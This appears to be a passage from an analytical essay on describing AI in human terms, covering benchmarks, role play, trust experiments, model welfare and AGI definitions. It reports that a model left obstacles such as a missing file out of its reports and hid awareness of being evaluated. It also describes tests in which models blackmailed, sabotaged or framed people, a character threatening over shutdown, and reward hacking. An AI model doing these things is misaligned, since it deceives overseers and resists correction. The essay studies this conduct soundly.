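Bender also holds that language models learn only the form of language and have no access to its meaning. In 2021 Bender and three co-authors called such models "stochastic parrots", because they string words together according to probability. They meant the phrase partly as a warning about what the models could be trusted to do, and that warning is now out of date. Models have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and computers have checked the proofs. A defender of Bender's view can still say that the models understand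 nothing, since Bender's idea of understanding includes an intention to communicate. But a lack of understanding in that sense no longer implies much about what a model can do.

### People as a yardstick

Bender describes how a modest comparison with people can turn into a larger claim. The creators of SuperGLUE, a benchmark of short reading tasks, called it a "rigorous test of language understanding". In 2021 Microsoft announced that one of its models had surpassed human performance on the benchmark. Journalists then reported that the model had outperformed humans in understanding natural language. The scores showed only that the model had chosen more right answers than people had on one set of questions. Nobody had established that it used the same ability a person would.

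A person's test score supports conclusions about abilities the test didn't measure, because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can prove a research-level theorem can almost certainly remember what they tried ten minutes ago. Astra nearly cleared a benchmark of advanced mathematics, but with the standard setup it seems to have lost its place in simple games. Someone who thought of it as a brilliant mathematician would not have expected this.

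That is a good reason to stop describing whole systems as "human-level", but not to stop measuring them against people. A hospital choosing between a radiologist and a program that is 94% accurate needs to know the radiologist's accuracy on the same scans. Such comparisons are useful as long as they specify the task, the people and the conditions, as ARC Prize's comparison of Astra with members of the public did.

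### Geniuses and employees

Describing AI in terms of human roles brings in assumptions unrelated to ability. An employee usually remembers last week's work, has a reputation to protect and can lose the job. A country has territory and interests of its own. Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" vividly conveys how much work many fast copies of a model could do, but it is misleading about how independent they would be.

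If each reviewer misses one fault in ten, three people working independently will all miss a given fault only once in a thousand times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). But if the reviewers are three copies of one model that miss exactly the same faults, all three will still miss one fault in ten. Real copies would fall between these extremes, because their answers vary a little and their instructions can differ. Even so, a company that replaces three human reviewers with three copies of one model may be losing most of the safety it thinks it has kept.

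"Drop-in worker" also suggests that a job will stay the same when a machine takes it over from a person. But the software company that He and colleagues studied rebuilt its review process as AI wrote more of its code. A developer who pictures a replacement employee may also never consider building a tool that makes the existing employee better at the job.

Roles can also obscure who is responsible. Bender describes handing difficult decisions to supposedly impartial machines as "an exercise in shirking accountability", because people chose the machine, its data and its rules. Users can easily lose sight of those people, as a dispute over Anthropic's models shows. Breunig (2026) reports in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* that some users had recently claimed Claude was silently sabotaging their projects, especially in machine learning. Anthropic had openly said it limited some of Claude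 Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training. With the earlier Fable 5, it had gone further, adding safeguards that made the model less effective at such work without telling the user, a policy it reversed after criticism.

If one of these measures made a project fail, a user who says "Claude sabotaged me" is blaming the wrong party, since people at Anthropic made the decision. A model might also have done more than the user asked, which is the possibility in Breunig's title. Some accusers apparently took the model's apology as confirmation, but Breunig points out that it isn't evidence of anything. A chatbot that has learned to be agreeable is likely to apologise when accused, whatever caused the failure.

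Giving AI a human role is the hardest of the three habits to justify, because a plain description, such as "many copies of one model working at high speed", conveys the scale just as well.

### Whether humanlike descriptions change trust

Critics often warn that humanlike language makes people trust AI too much, but the experiments only partly support this. In 2024 Nanna Inie and three colleagues, including Bender, showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products, some of which used humanlike terms and some of which avoided them. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in humanlike terms. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) notes that a 2025 study also found no overall effect, but that the effect may depend on the technology, the wording and what the researchers measure.

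*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Those who saw the companion video believed more strongly that the models had mental capacities such as intentions and memory. A description can therefore change what people think a system is. A follow-up study found no simple answer to whether they then rely on it more.

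Changing the chatbot itself is a stronger test than changing a description of it. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers built more and less humanlike versions of a chatbot, then had users decide how many of 100 points to entrust to it in a game with real rewards. The average amounts entrusted to the most and least humanlike versions differed by 0.002 standard deviations (t(1194) = 0.038, p = 0.969). The comparison covers about 1,200 people, so if the two groups were equal in size, the data are hard to reconcile with an average effect larger than about 0.11 standard deviations, which would be small.

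Although the design did not affect trust on average, Japanese participants who used one of the mixed designs reported less trust and were less inclined to use the chatbot again. People also wrote more to the humanlike versions, so the design did affect their behaviour.

A chatbot's manner may affect trust more than whether it seems human. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people hold more than 2,000 conversations with chatbots that varied in warmth, competence and empathy. Warmth predicted both how much people trusted a chatbot and how human it seemed. Competence predicted trust but not humanlikeness, so people can trust a chatbot for its competence without seeing it as a person. Banning mental words from product descriptions would probably do little to reduce misplaced trust as long as the products remain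 warm and fluent.

### The intentional stance and role play

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to use mental words without first deciding whether a machine has a mind. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. A person taking the physical stance applies the laws of physics. A person taking the design stance assumes that the thing will work as its maker intended, so an alarm clock will ring at the set time. A person taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

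A chess program shows why the intentional stance is useful. Any decent player can predict that the program will capture an undefended queen, because that helps it to win, but nobody could predict the move from the voltages in its circuits, and few people could from its code. Dennett thought that any system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted in this way really does have beliefs, in the only sense that matters. Other philosophers require more, such as consciousness or the right kind of internal states. People can use the stance without settling that disagreement, provided that it predicts better than a simpler description. It adds nothing for a thermostat, but it may add a good deal for an agent that works around a blocked permission to finish a task.

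Dennett did not think this justified companies presenting machines as people. In 2023 he argued in *The Atlantic* that governments should outlaw "counterfeit people", meaning AI that passes for human.

The intentional stance works badly when a system has no stable set of beliefs, which is sometimes true of language models. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and two colleagues illustrated this in a 2023 paper in *Nature* with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A language model may produce the sentence "I have thought of an object" without having selected one. If the user regenerates the final answer several times from the same point, it may be a different object each time, always consistent with the earlier replies. A user who concluded that the model had been thinking of a teapot would then be wrong, even if "a teapot"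 was the model's answer.

Shanahan and his colleagues therefore describe a chatbot as playing a character. They apply mental words to the character and statistical terms to the system that produces it. This is a middle position, because it keeps the everyday vocabulary while reminding people that the character may change with the prompt. It is not meant to be reassuring, since a model playing a character who is afraid of being switched off can still send a threatening email, and the recipient is no better off if the fear was part of a role.

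The account best explains behavior that a model has learned from human writing. It explains less about habits learned through trial and error, such as exploiting a flaw in an automatic test to get a higher score, because a model can develop these without any example in human writing.

### The missing file

GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes left obstacles, such as a missing file, out of its reports, which provides a case for comparing these vocabularies. If an agent has to check some accounts against a file that is missing, and it reports that the check is complete, a user might say that the agent lied about the file. The table compares this description with three others.

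| Description | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The report did not mention that the file was missing | The same omission if the same task is repeated |
| The model overlooked the missing file | Omissions as common when the user can see the folder as when the user cannot |
| Training rewarded reports that sounded complete | Omissions about many kinds of obstacle, especially those that graders could not see |
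| The model lied about the missing file | Fewer omissions when the user can check, and other steps to hide the gap, such as invented figures |

Researchers could test these predictions by running the task 200 times and telling the model in half of the runs that the user has the folder open. Suppose the model did not mention the missing file in 40 of the 100 runs where the user could not see the folder, and in 5 of the 100 where the user could. These numbers are invented, but a gap like that would be hard to explain as an oversight.

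The researchers could then report, without any mental words, that omissions are eight times as common when the prompt gives no sign that the user can check. This is better than "the model lied" because it is precise and other people can repeat the test. But the idea of lying suggested the test, since liars usually care whether they will be found out. It also suggests looking for the same pattern in reports about failed tests, missed deadlines and costs, while the neutral sentence covers only files and folders. Without the idea of lying, researchers could still describe the cases they have observed, but they would lose a guide to finding new ones.

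"Lied" also implies things that may be false. A human liar usually remembers the lie the next day and may confess if pressed, but a model may have no record of the earlier session, and its confession might be as uninformative as the apologies Breunig describes. OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. This is easier to explain if the omissions came from a bad reporting habit than if they came from a settled wish to deceive, though it doesn't rule out deception.

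Looking inside the model can help decide between these descriptions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe in words another's activations, the numbers it computes as it works. A third model had to rebuild those numbers from the description alone, so the description had to preserve the information in them. They used the method at Anthropic to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated.

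"Believed" has a fairly definite meaning here, namely that the activations carried information about an evaluation that the model's output left out. One weakness of the method is that its training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward truthful explanations, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other techniques. It would be pedantic to avoid the word "lied" if a similar check showed that the agent's activations carried information about the missing file while it wrote that the work was complete, and if the omissions depended on whether the user could find out.

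### Training a character

The best evidence for keeping some human vocabulary comes from training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training to try to reduce its misbehaviour in three tests based on fictional dilemmas. In these tests, a model acting on its own could reach its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The researchers measured how often the model misbehaved, averaged over the three tests.

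| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| A set of these nearly three times as large | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | About 1% |

The advice conversations achieved this with about 1/28 as much text as the largest set of dilemmas, although they looked much less like the tests. In these conversations, a person had to make the decision and the model only gave advice. The model trained on them also did better in a broader automated audit, whereas training on the dilemmas had mainly improved performance on similar dilemmas. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution,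 Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate rose to 19%.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on fiction about well-behaved AIs also reduced the rate of blackmail, from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues then wrote about 12,000 stories whose characters set healthy boundaries and handled self-criticism well, reasoning that a model's knowledge of characters comes largely from human psychology. Adding these stories cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, though any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked equally well. Anthropic gives a similar reason for using words like "virtue" and "wisdom" in the constitution: it expects a model trained on human writing to reason with human concepts.

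These results fit the role-play account well. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treated the tests as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in science fiction. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Researchers have also seen the opposite effect, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad behaviours makes it behave badly in general. In both cases it was useful to ask what sort of character would behave this way, because the idea of a character helps to predict how far a model's habits will spread. Farrell and colleagues could fairly add that these characters come from human culture, as their theory would predict, so the cultural view explains where the habits come from.

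The comparison with human character has limits. After training on the constitution, models answered differently when researchers asked what "Claude" thinks than when they asked what "you" think, which would be very strange in a person. The experiments mostly used smaller and older models. Kutasov and colleagues also do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

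By December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was more cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier results, since Kutasov and colleagues had also found that the most obvious kind of training transferred badly. A model's good conduct in one setting is therefore weaker evidence of how it will behave in another than it would be for a person whose character one knew well. Developers can use the idea of character to choose training data, but they still have to test the model in each setting where people will use it.

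### Whether a model can be mistreated

Using mental words to predict a model's behaviour does not settle whether it can feel anything. Anthropic treats that question as open. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* reports that in October 2026 the company announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, which took effect on 12 November. The rule covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, that is, whether their interests matter for their own sake.

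Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot reports that he later called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. This second argument could be right even if models did suffer. It assumes, as Kutasov and colleagues do, that training a model on text about itself affects how it behaves. A laboratory could test that by training some models on documents that say their welfare matters and otherwise identical models on documents that deny it, then comparing how readily they accept being shut down.

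Suleyman's worry applies less directly to Anthropic's rule, which restricts users and does not require anyone to teach the model anything. A cautious company could forbid gratuitous cruelty without giving up much, even if it is unsure whether the cruelty harms anyone. But the rule is not about how capable a model is, so a model could count as AGI without having any welfare to protect.

### AGI without a human comparison

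Researchers can define general intelligence without mentioning people. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did so in their measure of universal intelligence, which scores an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ with bounded rewards that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An agent scores well if it does well in many environments, with simple ones counting for more. An environment whose shortest program is 20 bits longer counts for about a millionth as much, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million.

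The measure has serious practical problems. No program can calculate K for every environment, so researchers have to approximate it. The scores also depend on which programming language they use to measure length, and an unusual choice can change the ranking of agents. Even if these problems were solved, someone would still have to choose the score at which AGI begins, and the obvious choice is a human's score.

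Other thresholds more successfully avoid comparisons with people, such as OpenAI's "critical" level for cybersecurity and the profit figure reportedly used in its old contract with Microsoft. A regulator could list such thresholds without mentioning human intelligence, and the list would probably be more useful than a declaration that AGI had arrived. But it would define particular dangers or commercial results, and a system could meet several of the thresholds while being unable to do most of what people do.

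The usual definition of AGI therefore depends on a comparison with people, because general software counts as AGI only if it matches them. The definition does not need the other two comparisons.
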